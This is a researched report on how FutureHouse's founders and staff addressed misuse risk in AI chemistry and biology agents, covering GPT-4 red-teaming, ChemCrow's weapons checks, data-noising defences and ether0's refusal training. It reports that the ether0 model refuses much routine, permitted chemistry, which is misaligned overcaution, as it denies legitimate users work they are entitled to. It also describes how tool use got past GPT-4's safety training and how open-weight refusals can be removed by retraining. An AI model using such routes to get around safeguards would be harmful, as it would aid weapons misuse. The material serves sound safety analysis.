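# What FutureHouse's founders and staff have said about the misuse risk of AI scientist agents

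## FutureHouse, its founders and White's tests of GPT-4

FutureHouse is a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco that builds AI systems for scientific work, mostly in biology. Sam Rodriques, a physicist and bioengineer, and Andrew White, a chemical engineer, founded it in 2023 with backing from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Its software searches the scientific literature, analyses data, suggests hypotheses and plans experiments. This help might also be useful to someone trying to make a weapon, and both founders have discussed that possibility publicly. Most of the public statements are White's. He was testing OpenAI's language model GPT-4 for this risk more than a year before FutureHouse was announced, and he still refers to his findings.

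### The founders and their two organisations

Rodriques received his doctorate in physics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019, according to the Milken Institute's short biography, *Samuel Rodriques*. He worked on gene therapy and techniques for mapping the brain. He briefly ran a laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute before starting FutureHouse, according to the staff page of Edison Scientific, the company he now heads.

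White came to AI from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that studies how very large numbers of molecules behave together. In his first podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House* (late 2024), he traced the change to a 2019 sabbatical among researchers who were applying machine learning to the physical sciences. Afterwards he wrote a textbook on deep learning for molecules and materials. With a colleague at New York University, he began using one of OpenAI's early code-writing models to operate simulation software, when few chemists were doing anything like this. He was an associate professor at the University of Rochester when FutureHouse launched, and the university's *Faculty Member is Helping Former Google CEO* (2023) describes him as on academic leave to serve as FutureHouse's head of science.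 He is now Edison's chief technology officer.

In the founding announcement, *Announcing FutureHouse*, Rodriques (2023) set out a ten-year mission to build semi-autonomous AIs for research. He argued that a nonprofit is unusually free to put responsible use first, and that this freedom would help FutureHouse's AI scientists speed up research "without sacrificing safety or empowering bad actors". This is a statement of intent, since he named no particular measure for preventing misuse.

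In November 2025 the founders spun out Edison Scientific, a for-profit company, to develop and sell FutureHouse's agents. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, Rodriques and White (2025) explained that senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had asked about the agents, and that building a commercial product was a poor use of charitable money. The two men would run both organisations for the time being, under controls on conflicts of interest. The announcement does not mention misuse. Edison raised $70 million in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). FutureHouse now describes the two organisations as independent, with separate governance and a shared office, and says that the systems it first developed belong to Edison's platform. Edison therefore largely decides who may use them and for what.

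Six of these systems matter here. Skarlinski, Nadolski and colleagues (2025), in *FutureHouse Platform*, introduced the first four in May 2025.

- Crow searches the literature and returns short, scholarly answers.
- Falcon produces long literature reviews and can also query specialist databases.
- Owl looks for earlier work, to answer the question "Has anyone done this before?"
- Phoenix, a version of White's earlier chemistry agent ChemCrow, helps researchers plan chemistry experiments.
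- Robin combines several agents to generate hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. It picked out an existing glaucoma drug as a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness.
- Kosmos is Robin's successor. In a single run it reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of analysis code, according to Rodriques and Hinks (2025), in *Kosmos*.

### Dual-use risk, and how an agent differs from a chat assistant

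Dual-use risk is the risk that research or a tool made for good ends is also used to cause harm. The most serious cases involve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and hazards. In a March 2025 interview with Duoto, *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*, Rodriques acknowledged the risk in his own field: "If you can manipulate biology, you can also create things that are very dangerous." He also objected to people assuming that FutureHouse's work will be dangerous. He stressed that in biology, somebody still has to make the thing in the real world. Carrying out a harmful plan takes a person with materials and a laboratory.

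How much software can help with that depends partly on the kind of software. A chat assistant is a language model that answers questions in text and takes no other action. The reader has to catch any errors. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a database, a calculator, a web search or a program that places orders. At each step, the model writes what to do next and names a tool. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's working text, and the model continues from there for as many rounds as the task needs.

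Critics had compared language models to parrots, which repeat what they hear. White told Duoto that the models became much more accurate when he paired them with outside tools, and that this reminded him of crows, which use tools to solve puzzles. That is why so many FutureHouse systems are named after birds. Pairing models with tools also matters for misuse, because a tool can correct a model's mistakes before the user sees them, and because some tools take actions in the world as well as provide information.

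### White's tests, August to December 2022

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outside experts for red teaming, which means trying to make a system do harm so that its developer can fix the faults. Some people at OpenAI were thinking about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. White told The Cognitive Revolution that they looked for researchers who worked on both language models and chemistry, found very few, and asked him to join. At first, he said, "nobody knew what they were doing," and he remembered trying things more or less at random. Murgia (2023) reported in *OpenAI's red team*, a *Financial Times* article, that the experts each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and that most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour.

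White was alarmed at first. He asked GPT-4 how to make chemical weapons and got coherent, step-by-step answers, which no language model had given him before. They looked convincing enough that he thought they would change how people released models.

White then checked the chemistry by drawing the structures and following the atoms from one step to the next, and found that the procedures were made up. Researchers call this kind of fluent, confident but false output hallucination. He was unsettled by how plausible the surrounding reasoning remained, since even an expert had needed pencil and paper to find the errors. Through October and into early November, he thought there was "nothing to this" apart from a pleasant incremental improvement on earlier models.

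In late November and December, White connected GPT-4 to outside tools, borrowing ideas other developers were trying at the time. The tools handled the molecules, so the model no longer had to produce the chemistry unaided, and he found he could make real progress on chemical tasks. His concern returned, this time with better reason. He recalled thinking, "Actually, this is maybe a big deal."

This is one man's memory of events two years earlier, and he was visibly unsure of some dates. But a document from the time supports the middle part of his story. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks and the steps taken to reduce them. In the section on weapons, OpenAI reported that the model's answers were often wrong or too vague to use, and that errors were more likely in longer responses and multi-step instructions. It noted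 that such errors could sabotage or delay an attacker.

White's autumn verdict was nonetheless a little too dismissive. The same section reports that testers put questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. This is a rough measure of uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the sources they already had. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*, wrote that there had been no rigorous comparison of speed, and Lauren Kahn, a security researcher who also tested the model, told him that she "didn't think it was that scary". OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to produce a weapon, since a would-be maker also needs materials and equipment that are hard to get.

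### What White and OpenAI made public in 2023

The *Financial Times* reported White's findings on 14 April 2023. He told Murgia that GPT-4 had, at his request, proposed a compound with potential as a chemical weapon. He had given the model access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers through what the article calls plug-ins, and the system had then found somewhere that could make the compound. White expected such tools to let everyone do chemistry faster and more accurately, but he also saw a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry" and said that the risk already existed.

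Murgia does not report that anyone made the compound or established that it would work. The episode is also consistent with White's finding that the model invented its chemistry when it worked unaided, because here it had plug-ins, which were part of the later stage of his tests. Murgia also wrote that the findings allowed OpenAI to ensure that such results would not appear in the public release, but OpenAI claimed less than that. In its card, the company described its safety measures as "limited" and, in some cases, "brittle".

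The card's own example of GPT-4 using chemistry tools is milder than the newspaper's. In it, a tester gave an early version of the model several tools, including a literature search, a molecule lookup and a check on what suppliers sell. Starting from a harmless cancer drug, the model had to find similar compounds that a customer could buy, and buy one. It succeeded, and OpenAI warned that someone could do the same with a dangerous compound.

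The tester actually ordered the chemical, and it arrived despite some friction from the supplier's checks. OpenAI could not tell whether those checks had failed or whether the supplier had recognised the tester as a genuine university researcher, and it called for more investigation. The order, the only physical step in the example, is therefore weak evidence of what someone without credentials could obtain.

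There is good circumstantial evidence that the tester was White. The tester worked at a university, the tools resemble the ones White described to the *Financial Times*, and White was connecting GPT-4 to chemistry tools in late 2022. But the card refers only to "the red teamer", and its acknowledgements list Andrew D. White alphabetically among some forty testers without specifying each person's work. Any citation of the example as White's should note that this is an inference.

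OpenAI says it chose the card's examples to illustrate particular dangers, so this single success doesn't show how often the combination failed. The example also doesn't show how the released model would have behaved, because the early version had only minimal safety measures.

Even so, White's account and the card both place the danger in the tools. In late 2024, after also testing OpenAI's later model o1, White told The Cognitive Revolution that language models learn chemistry in an odd order. He said they reason rather well about the rules of a reaction or the properties of a molecule, but slip on mechanical work such as counting atoms and electrons. Chemistry software does that work well, so it supplied the accuracy GPT-4 lacked and removed the weakness that had reassured White in October. Someone who judged GPT-4 by its conversation alone would have concluded there was "nothing to this".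 White also recalled that the safeguards OpenAI was then developing had no influence at all once the model was using tools, although he was describing unfinished measures, not those in the public release.

Other red-team members whom Murgia interviewed also worried about connecting language models to outside sources of knowledge. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wanted far more robust safety evaluations before such systems were given broad access to the internet. Kahn was calm about GPT-4 on its own, but she told Gaulkin that it was important to ask what would change if someone connected the model to other systems. None of them had run White's chemistry tests, so although they agreed with him about where to look for danger, their comments don't establish how large it is.

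Models have moved far beyond GPT-4's abilities. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its biology laboratory had used AI agents to discover an unusual pattern of DNA in viruses (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). In late 2022 White stumbled on an arrangement in which a language model leaves the exact work to specialised software. That arrangement has lasted much better than GPT-4, and White went straight on to use it in ChemCrow.

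## ChemCrow, its safety checks and the official reaction

ChemCrow is a chemistry agent that runs on GPT-4. White developed it with Sam Cox, also at Rochester, and with Andres Bran and Philippe Schwaller at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The four posted a preprint in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox et al., 2023) argued that chemists already had excellent software, but that most of it was hard to learn and each program worked in isolation. It proposed that a language model could operate the programs for them. The preprint went through several revisions, which expanded the safety checks and shortened the discussion of misuse. A journal published the final version in May 2024, with Oliver Schilter and Carlo Baldassari as additional authors.

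Work on ChemCrow began before FutureHouse launched. FutureHouse's staff page *Andrew White* lists it among the projects he led there, and the journal version includes FutureHouse among its affiliations, but White signed the early preprint as a Rochester chemist. The paper's statements about misuse are therefore the views of White and his co-authors, who do not include Rodriques.

### How ChemCrow works

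ChemCrow runs GPT-4 in a loop with a fixed format. GPT-4 receives the user's request and a description of each tool, then writes a "Thought" about the next step, an "Action" that names a tool and an "Action Input" for it. The tool's result comes back as an "Observation", and GPT-4 returns to "Thought" until it has a final answer.

The final version of ChemCrow has 18 tools. Some search the web or the scientific literature, and one runs Python code. Others convert a chemical name into a structure, look up a price, compare two molecules, predict the product of a reaction or plan a synthesis. One tool sends the finished plan over the internet to RoboRXN, IBM's robotic laboratory.

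This last tool made the project unusual in 2023. Asked to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent, ChemCrow chose DEET, worked out a procedure and had the robot make it. The robot also made three known organocatalysts, small carbon-based molecules that speed up reactions. RoboRXN often rejects computer-written procedures, for instance because they call for too little solvent, and a person normally has to correct them. ChemCrow used the error messages to revise its procedure until the platform accepted it. Even so, Bran, Cox and colleagues wrote in the journal version, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (2024), that someone with access to the same tools could probably have got the same result by using them one at a time.

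Four expert chemists compared ChemCrow's answers with those of GPT-4 alone and strongly preferred ChemCrow's, especially on the harder tasks. GPT-4 did better only where it could recall a well-known answer, such as how to make paracetamol. The team also had a separate copy of GPT-4 grade the answers, and it favoured GPT-4's fluent mistakes, the same kind of mistake that had briefly fooled White in 2022.

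Both results bear on dual-use risk. The tools helped most with unfamiliar molecules, which are the hardest to research with a search engine. And a safety test that used only a language model as judge could have rated the more capable system as less capable.

### The safety checks

The journal version describes guardrails (measures that stop or limit harmful use) that apply when a user asks ChemCrow how to make a compound or asks it to make one.

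1. ChemCrow automatically looks for the compound on lists of chemical weapons and their precursors. The lists come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and from the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinates export controls. A match stops the run at once. If there is no match, the tool measures how closely the compound's structure resembles those on the lists, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives a warning if the highest score is above 0.35.
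2. A second automatic check consults PubChem, a public database of chemicals, to see whether the compound has an "explosive" hazard rating. If it does, the user gets a warning or an error.
3. A third tool summarises the dangers to the person handling the compound and to the environment, along with its general hazards and any legal controls. Where PubChem has no information, GPT-4 may fill the gap but must state that it has done so.
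4. Before the robot starts work, ChemCrow asks the user for permission.

In the paper's harmless example, a user asks for a way to make paracetamol and for the relevant safety information. The compound is not on the weapons lists, so the run continues, and the answer includes general advice on laboratory safety.

Only the first two checks do much to stop someone who intends harm. The safety summary helps an honest user avoid an accident. The request for permission goes to the person who asked for the synthesis, so it prevents the robot from starting unexpectedly but does not hinder a malicious user. Bran and colleagues also say that operators and expert chemists provide a safeguard outside the software by closely reviewing what happens on any automated chemistry platform.

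The weapons check relies on a list, so it covers only substances that somebody has already identified. The similarity warning also covers some unlisted substances with similar structures, but the user still decides whether to proceed, and structural similarity is only a rough guide to toxicity.

The public version of ChemCrow leaves out some of the tools that the paper describes. The package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, gives the reason as "API usage restrictions and dual-use concern". (An API is the interface through which one program uses another.) A copy of the project's own description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, mentions only the API restrictions. Licensing probably accounts for part of the gap, since some of the tools depend on proprietary software, but neither page explains why any particular tool was left out.

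### How the discussion of misuse changed

In an early version of the preprint, Bran and colleagues warned about misuse far more bluntly than in the published article. They wrote that people could direct ChemCrow towards malicious ends "with relative ease", and that tools and simple instructions could get round the underlying model's safety training. They described a case in which ChemCrow helped to devise a new compound related to a nerve agent and to approach a company that makes compounds to order, which might not recognise the danger.

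They also included a milder demonstration, in which they asked for a way to make THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, and for the hazards involved. GPT-4 alone declined to describe a synthesis, on legal and ethical grounds. ChemCrow, running on the same model, identified the ingredients and reported their hazards. The GPT-4 grader gave ChemCrow's answer nine out of ten and the refusal five. This is a single example, but it fits White's recollection that OpenAI's unfinished safeguards had no effect once the model was using tools. At this stage, the team only suggested adding built-in safety checks in the future.

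A later revision of the paper, from May 2023 or after, added safety checks. It dropped the nerve-agent case but kept a passage on dual use, and its abstract still warned of a "significant risk of misuse". The team now wrote that they had designed the safety measures to withstand prompt engineering, meaning requests worded to get around a restriction, but they offered little evidence for this. One of their 14 test tasks triggers a safety check when a user asks for a molecule similar to nitroglycerin, and ChemCrow stops after finding that the compound is explosive. No user tries to disguise a harmful purpose in any of the 14 tasks.

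By October 2023 the passage on dual use was gone too. In the journal version, the section called "Risk-mitigation strategies" has one subsection, on unintended risks. It covers accidents among people without laboratory training and wrong answers caused by gaps in the model's knowledge of chemistry. It also includes advice to check results against the literature and a call for clearer rules on who owns the molecules and procedures that such systems generate. Deliberate misuse has no paragraph of its own and comes up only in connection with the weapons check, which the article oddly presents as a tool for reducing *unintended* risks, and in a brief closing mention of access controls and ethical policies.

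Bran and colleagues also now considered extensive mitigation "not currently essential", arguing that ChemCrow presents risks similar to those of its individual open-source tools. They said developers should reconsider if new tools brought notable new risks. This claim about uplift is fairly convincing for a trained chemist, who could run the tools separately, but less so for a layperson. The same article recommends ChemCrow partly because it lowers barriers for non-experts, presumably including those with bad intentions. Not all the tools are open source, either. RoboRXN belongs to IBM, and its controlled access is itself a form of mitigation.

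The team gives no reason for the change of emphasis. It isn't reliable evidence that White changed his mind, because the paper has six authors and reviewers may have asked for cuts. In December 2024 he still described the checks as protection against malicious use, in *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, which he wrote with Mayk Caldas Ramos and Christopher Collison.

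### Censoring data instead of filtering answers

In the same month as the first ChemCrow preprint, White released a more systematic treatment of misuse with Quintina Campbell, a colleague in chemical engineering at Rochester, and Jonathan Herington, from the university's department of health humanities and bioethics. *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2023) responded in part to a well-known experiment by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who altered their drug-discovery model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours the model proposed 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents and new compounds that it predicted to be even more toxic. For safety reasons, nobody made the new compounds to test those predictions.

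Campbell and colleagues describe an attack as a series of barriers. An attacker must choose a method, then design, manufacture, test and use the weapon. Each step requires some expertise or resources, and an attacker who fails at any of them causes no harm. Policymakers can judge where an intervention would help most by estimating how likely different attackers are to pass each barrier. The paper covers only one step, the design of new toxic molecules.

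It divides attackers by their resources. Low-resource attackers are ordinary people with no sophisticated knowledge of chemistry or machine learning, who can buy only what consumers can buy. Moderate-resource attackers are committed and reasonably knowledgeable individuals or small groups with some access to laboratory equipment or powerful computers. Its example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. High-resource attackers are states or organisations of similar capacity, which can recruit specialists and work for years. Campbell and colleagues aimed to stop technically competent people with low or moderate resources. They did not expect to stop high-resource attackers, who could rebuild the data and models for themselves.

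They then sort the possible defences by where each one acts.

| Level | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inference (while someone is using the model) | Rejecting risky requests; filtering out dangerous answers | Attackers with moderate or high resources can get round it |
| Model (during or after training) | Making a model perform badly on sensitive molecules, or resist retraining for harmful tasks | Attackers can train a different model; a chemical group that makes one molecule toxic may be essential in a harmless one |
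| Data (before training) | Leaving out sensitive records, or adding random errors to them | Models can sometimes extrapolate to the missing compounds |

ChemCrow's weapons check belongs in the first row because it examines a compound at the moment of use and doesn't change the underlying model or data. Campbell and colleagues thought that such filters might stop people with very little expertise but would have limited effect on anyone with an elementary knowledge of machine learning. Attackers can work out what triggers a filter, and people who run a model on their own hardware can switch the filter off. Campbell and colleagues also cited the ChemCrow preprint among recent examples of GPT-4 helping with the synthesis of dangerous compounds.

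Part of this criticism does not apply to the checks that the team later added to ChemCrow. Campbell and colleagues were most worried about language models that filter themselves, because a clever prompt can mislead them. A fixed lookup in a list is harder to bypass that way. But anyone can download and edit ChemCrow's open-source code, so the checks offer little protection against a competent user who runs a private copy.

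Their own proposal is to add noise, or random error, to the sensitive part of a dataset before publishing it. Researchers could still train accurate models for ordinary molecules, but a model trained on the same data would perform badly on dangerous ones. They express the goal as an inequality:

E[(f̂(x; θ) − y)² | s = 1] ≫ E[(f̂(x; θ) − y)² | s = 0]

Here x describes a molecule, y is the true value of a property such as toxicity, and f̂(x; θ) is the model's prediction, where θ is the set of parameters learned in training. The label s is 1 for molecules in the sensitive region, such as those above a chosen level of toxicity, and 0 for all others. E means the average. The average squared error should be much larger for sensitive molecules than for the rest.

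Data owners can add the noise to y, the measured property, or to x, the description of the molecule. In theory, noise in y makes the predictions more erratic but still correct on average, while noise in x also makes them systematically wrong, because it flattens the trend the model learns between structure and property.

Campbell and colleagues tried this on three models of increasing complexity. The first, a cubic curve fitted to artificial data, behaved as the theory predicted. The second was a small neural network trained on artificial data with 50 input variables. In this network, noise in x produced larger errors in the sensitive region than deleting the sensitive data did.

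The third was a graph neural network, which represents a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. The team trained it on real measurements to predict lipophilicity, a molecule's preference for an oily solvent over water. They treated molecules above a threshold as sensitive and repeated the test with four different thresholds. Random numbers can't be added to a molecule, so they replaced each sensitive molecule with a similar one and kept the original measurement. Adding noise to y had little effect in most cases. Adding noise to x worked, but deleting the sensitive data generally worked too.

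The new method therefore beat plain deletion by less than one might hope. Its main advantage is that a data owner can choose how much noise to add, whereas deletion leaves the size of the error to chance. Campbell and colleagues recommended noise in x, noise in both, or deletion, and acknowledged that they were "far from solving" the problem. They tested a harmless property instead of toxicity and left the method's robustness to future work, so nobody in the study tried to clean the data as an attacker would. Noise also has a drawback for honest users, who need accurate toxicity predictions to avoid making something dangerous by accident.

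The method would have had little effect on ChemCrow, because it hinders people who train their own models on a shared dataset. ChemCrow uses a general language model that OpenAI had already trained, and it queries public databases as it runs.

### White's account of the official reaction

In Latent Space's January 2026 podcast interview, *Automating Science*, White recalled that the ChemCrow paper "set off this crazy storm" at a time when many people were anxious about AI progress. He said that he ended up visiting the White House, and that the national security adviser presented the paper to the President around the time of a summit with Sam Altman and other technology executives. White believed that no other preprint or peer-reviewed paper had received its own block of time on the President's schedule.

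White also met officials from several unnamed "three letter agencies". One group asked what ChemCrow meant for explosives. Another asked about "breakout time" for nuclear weapons, which usually means the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. He remembered telling them that he was not really sure. He thought they had come to him because so few people were experts in both AI and science. The nuclear question in particular went far beyond anything his team had tested, since ChemCrow planned the synthesis of small organic molecules and had nothing to do with enriching uranium.

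All of this is White's recollection, and there seems to be no independent confirmation. On air he was unsure of the adviser's name, remembering only that it was Jake and that a talk-show host was also called Jake. The Latent Space show notes give the name as Jake Sullivan and the length of the presentation as 30 minutes. They are weak corroboration, because they otherwise repeat White's story and misdate ChemCrow to March 2023. They also describe the public anxiety as fear of chemical and biological weapons, which is more specific than what White said.

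White told Latent Space that he came out of the episode with a lot of energy for the field. Rodriques was already planning a new kind of research organisation, which became FutureHouse, and White suggested building it around AI agents for science.

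## Safeguards on the agents and models FutureHouse released

FutureHouse opened its agents to the public on 1 May 2025, through a free website and an API. One of the first four agents was Phoenix, FutureHouse's deployment of ChemCrow. In the launch post, Skarlinski and colleagues said that Phoenix could propose molecules likely to bind to a chosen protein, within the user's limits on solubility, chemical groups or novelty. It could also check whether a compound was new, find its cost, predict how a reaction would turn out, and work out whether it was cheaper to buy a compound or make it.

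Any medicinal chemist would find this useful, but it is also close to what worried White when he connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools. The launch post describes Phoenix as a planning aid and doesn't mention a link to a robotic laboratory like ChemCrow's.

Skarlinski and colleagues called Phoenix experimental and warned that it "may make more mistakes" than the other agents because they had benchmarked it less deeply. They said they were releasing it anyway "in the spirit of rapid iteration". Their warning was about accuracy. They did not discuss misuse in the post or say whether Phoenix kept ChemCrow's check against lists of chemical weapons.

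Five weeks later, FutureHouse did describe some guardrails in its announcement of a chemistry model called ether0. Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025), in *ether0*, wrote that FutureHouse takes dual-use risk seriously and that "we already monitor and filter" the scientific agents on its platform. Rodriques and White are listed first in the byline, so the statement can be attributed to both founders. The brief statement doesn't explain what the filter looks for, whether a person reads the requests it catches, or what happens to a user who keeps making them. The word "already" shows that some measures existed by 5 June, but not that they were in place on launch day.

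### How the team trained ether0 to refuse

ether0 is a language model with 24 billion parameters. It takes a question in ordinary English, writes out its reasoning and answers with a molecule or a reaction. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, built it by giving further training to a small general-purpose model from the French company Mistral. They used 640,730 chemistry problems. In some, the model had to find a structure that matched a formula or make a molecule more soluble. In others, it had to pick purchasable ingredients that would react to give a target compound. On problems with open answers, ether0 beat the leading general-purpose models of the day and four human chemists working without reference tools.

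ether0's training set included 5,687 multiple-choice problems about safety and another 342 about LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. A drug designer needs this knowledge to keep a medicine from being poisonous, but someone else could use it to make a compound more poisonous. On the model card, the page that accompanies the download, FutureHouse acknowledges that ether0 "can modulate toxicity".

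After its main training, ether0 would help users with unsafe chemistry, so the team added a final phase to teach it to refuse. They wrote questions that a safe model should decline. Some were blatant, such as a request for an extremely explosive molecule, while others looked like ordinary training problems but involved a known chemical weapon. The team also included harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as a request for a compound with no deadly properties, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse just because of certain words.

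The method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For each question ether0 wrote a group of answers, and each answer received a reward r. Training then favoured answers that did better than the rest of their group, by an amount called the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. If a model never refuses, all the answers in a group are equally bad, so none has an advantage and the model can't learn to refuse. To solve this, the team added a ready-made refusal, complete with reasoning, to each group and gave it a reward of 1. If the model's own four answers all earn 0, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The refusal then has an advantage of +2 and each of the other answers has −0.5, so training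 pushes the model towards the refusal.

The safety training phase was fairly small, with 120 training steps on 104 processors, compared with 434 steps on 384 processors for the phase before it. The model kept training on ordinary chemistry problems alongside the safety questions. The team left safety until last because they didn't want to restrict what the model tried while it was learning chemistry, and because they wanted a procedure they could add to any later model.

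Afterwards, ether0 refused 80% of unsafe questions, and the team found no meaningful loss of accuracy on its chemistry tasks. In the announcement, Narayanan and colleagues say that they red-teamed the model "for general risk" and refer readers to the paper for the results, which seems to mean the refusal rate. They don't say how many unsafe questions they used or separate the blatant ones from the disguised ones, and they describe no attempt to persuade the model to comply. Red teaming usually implies a stronger test than a fixed set of questions.

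One version of the paper leaves out the safety phase, so readers can easily miss it. FutureHouse explains on the model card that the benchmark results there are for the model people can download, whereas those in the paper are from before the safety training.

The card gives more detail than the announcement about which substances the training covered. According to FutureHouse, ether0 learned to refuse requests about compounds on Schedules 1 and 2 of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, as well as standard malicious requests about explosives or poisons. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no use except as weapons, and Schedule 2 covers those with limited civilian uses. The description does not include Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, or the Australia Group's export-control list, which ChemCrow also checked.

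### Refusals of harmless requests

An outside test suggests that these refusals hinder legitimate users more than the team's own figures imply. *MolRGen* (2026), a study of how well reasoning models design new molecules, tested ether0 on 1,000 prompts. The model refused at least once on 983 of them, citing harmful or prohibited substances, although many of the prompts set standard goals for improving a molecule.

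ether0 refused in only about 11% of its attempts to generate a molecule, so the 98% figure isn't its refusal rate per attempt, and the testers evidently ran each prompt many times. When asked to predict a property of a molecule, it refused about 40% of the time, often on the grounds that the substance might be harmful.

The 40% figure is partly a result of using ether0 for something it was not built to do. FutureHouse trained it to answer with molecules, but these questions required numbers. The model card warns that ether0 can fail on questions well beyond its training tasks. The 11% figure is harder to excuse, because ether0 was built to design molecules. The team's own check could easily have missed the problem, since it measured accuracy on the kinds of question ether0 had trained on.

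*MolRGen* nevertheless calls safety constraints in such models necessary and desirable, and presents the refusals as a trade-off. But together with the 80% result, the refusals suggest that ether0 separated dangerous requests from safe ones only roughly. It accepted a fair share of the requests that the team considered unsafe and refused a good deal of routine chemistry.

### Open weights and the argument from tacit knowledge

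ether0 has open weights, and its licence permits any use. Anyone can therefore download the model, run it in private and train it further, out of reach of the monitoring and filtering on FutureHouse's platform. Refusal training tends to change how a model responds more than what it is able to do, and a modest amount of further training can often undo it. In this case the ability was certainly there, because the team added the safety phase after finding that the model would help with unsafe tasks.

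White's 2023 paper with Campbell and Herington had mentioned making models resist harmful retraining. Narayanan and colleagues describe no such measure for ether0 and don't discuss how hard it would be to remove the model's refusals.

FutureHouse also does not seem to have deleted or blurred sensitive data, though the 2023 paper recommended it. Its description of how it prepared the training data includes no step for removing hazardous compounds. Late in training, it did discourage answers containing peroxides, hydrazine or nitro groups, which are common in explosives, but it says it did so because these groups are undesirable in drugs.

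The nearest thing to a reply is FutureHouse's argument that ether0 is of little help with practical laboratory work. In the announcement, Narayanan and colleagues say that the model has "little to no utility" for tacit knowledge, the laboratory know-how that is hard to learn from written sources. Their examples are setting up reaction conditions and carrying out the workup, which separates the product from the rest of the reaction mixture. On the model card, FutureHouse adds purification and scale-up, and claims that ether0 gives no uplift on such tasks beyond a web search or a language model of similar size. If this is right, it would still hold after someone removed the model's refusals.

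The way the team built ether0 somewhat supports the argument. Narayanan and colleagues report that the intensive chemistry training destroyed the original model's ability to hold a conversation, and that they didn't train ether0 to use tools. It is also poor at recalling the common names of compounds. Someone whose reaction had failed could not talk the problem through with it. But the team reports no trial comparing people's laboratory work with and without the model, so the claim that it gives no uplift rests on judgement.

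The argument also covers only part of the risk. Tacit knowledge matters most in making a compound, and ether0's strength is in designing one. FutureHouse did address design in an earlier version of the card, reasoning that people generally already know the structures of toxic and narcotic compounds, so the model's ability to adjust toxicity was not a significant safety risk. White later revised the passage. The reasoning works for known poisons but hardly applies to new ones, like those in Urbina's experiment. Someone would still have to make a new compound, though, and the shortage of tacit knowledge would matter at that stage.

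The refusals may deter a casual user who makes a plain request, but a competent chemist could probably remove them or find someone who could. That chemist would still have to do the laboratory work largely unaided, so the argument from tacit knowledge is a better defence of the release than the refusals are.

It is less clear how far the argument applies to ether0 combined with other software. FutureHouse put ether0 into Phoenix on the day of the release, and Phoenix had the chemistry tools that ether0 lacked. The platform's monitoring and filtering applied there, but the safety passage in the announcement does not cover what ether0 and Phoenix could do together.

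### Robin and Kosmos

Robin and Kosmos automate more of the research process than Phoenix does. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from the name of a disease, searches the literature, proposes laboratory tests and candidate drugs, and interprets the results. Researchers decide which candidates to test, run all the experiments, upload the data and tell Robin what kind of analysis they want. The paper's abstract, introduction and results contain nothing on misuse.

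Ghareeb and colleagues report that Robin writes only outlines of experiments, which a scientist has to turn into working procedures. They want future versions to supply detailed methods that need very little human translation. A system that did this well would write down some of the practical knowledge that FutureHouse relied on ether0 lacking.

A scientist gives Kosmos an existing dataset and an objective. For up to 12 hours, it alternates between analysing the data, reading papers and forming hypotheses, then writes up its findings. People still have to run any new experiments and check the conclusions. Rodriques, Hinks and their co-authors report that independent scientists judged 79.4% of its statements accurate, but only 57.9% of those that combined data analysis with literature. Their paper's abstract, introduction and description of the system do not mention misuse.

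### Edison Scientific's Molecules agent

Phoenix had evidently become Molecules by the end of 2025. Caldas Ramos and Cox (2025), in *Molecules*, say that Edison Scientific's chemistry agent was developed from ChemCrow and first appeared on the platform in May 2025. Of the agents released that month, only Phoenix fits that description. Cox had earlier worked on ChemCrow, and Caldas Ramos on ether0.

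Molecules has more than 30 chemistry tools, many more than ChemCrow had. It can plan a synthesis in several steps, find prices and link to the sellers' pages, search the literature for recent methods, and use ether0 to design a molecule. In Caldas Ramos and Cox's example, a user asks how to make caffeine from purchasable ingredients and whether it would be cheaper to buy ten grams. Molecules finds a one-step route, prices the ingredients and looks for published yields. It finds no definite figure, so it assumes a yield of 70% and completes the calculation.

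Caldas Ramos and Cox report that ether0 alone correctly answered 43.7% of FutureHouse's own set of ether0 problems, while Molecules, the agent that combines ether0 with tools, answered 60.2%. White had seen tools improve GPT-4's results in the same way in 2022. A safety assessment of ether0 alone would therefore underestimate what the agent can do. The literature search also slightly weakens the argument from tacit knowledge. Published methods are not tacit, but an agent that finds them leaves the user with less to work out.

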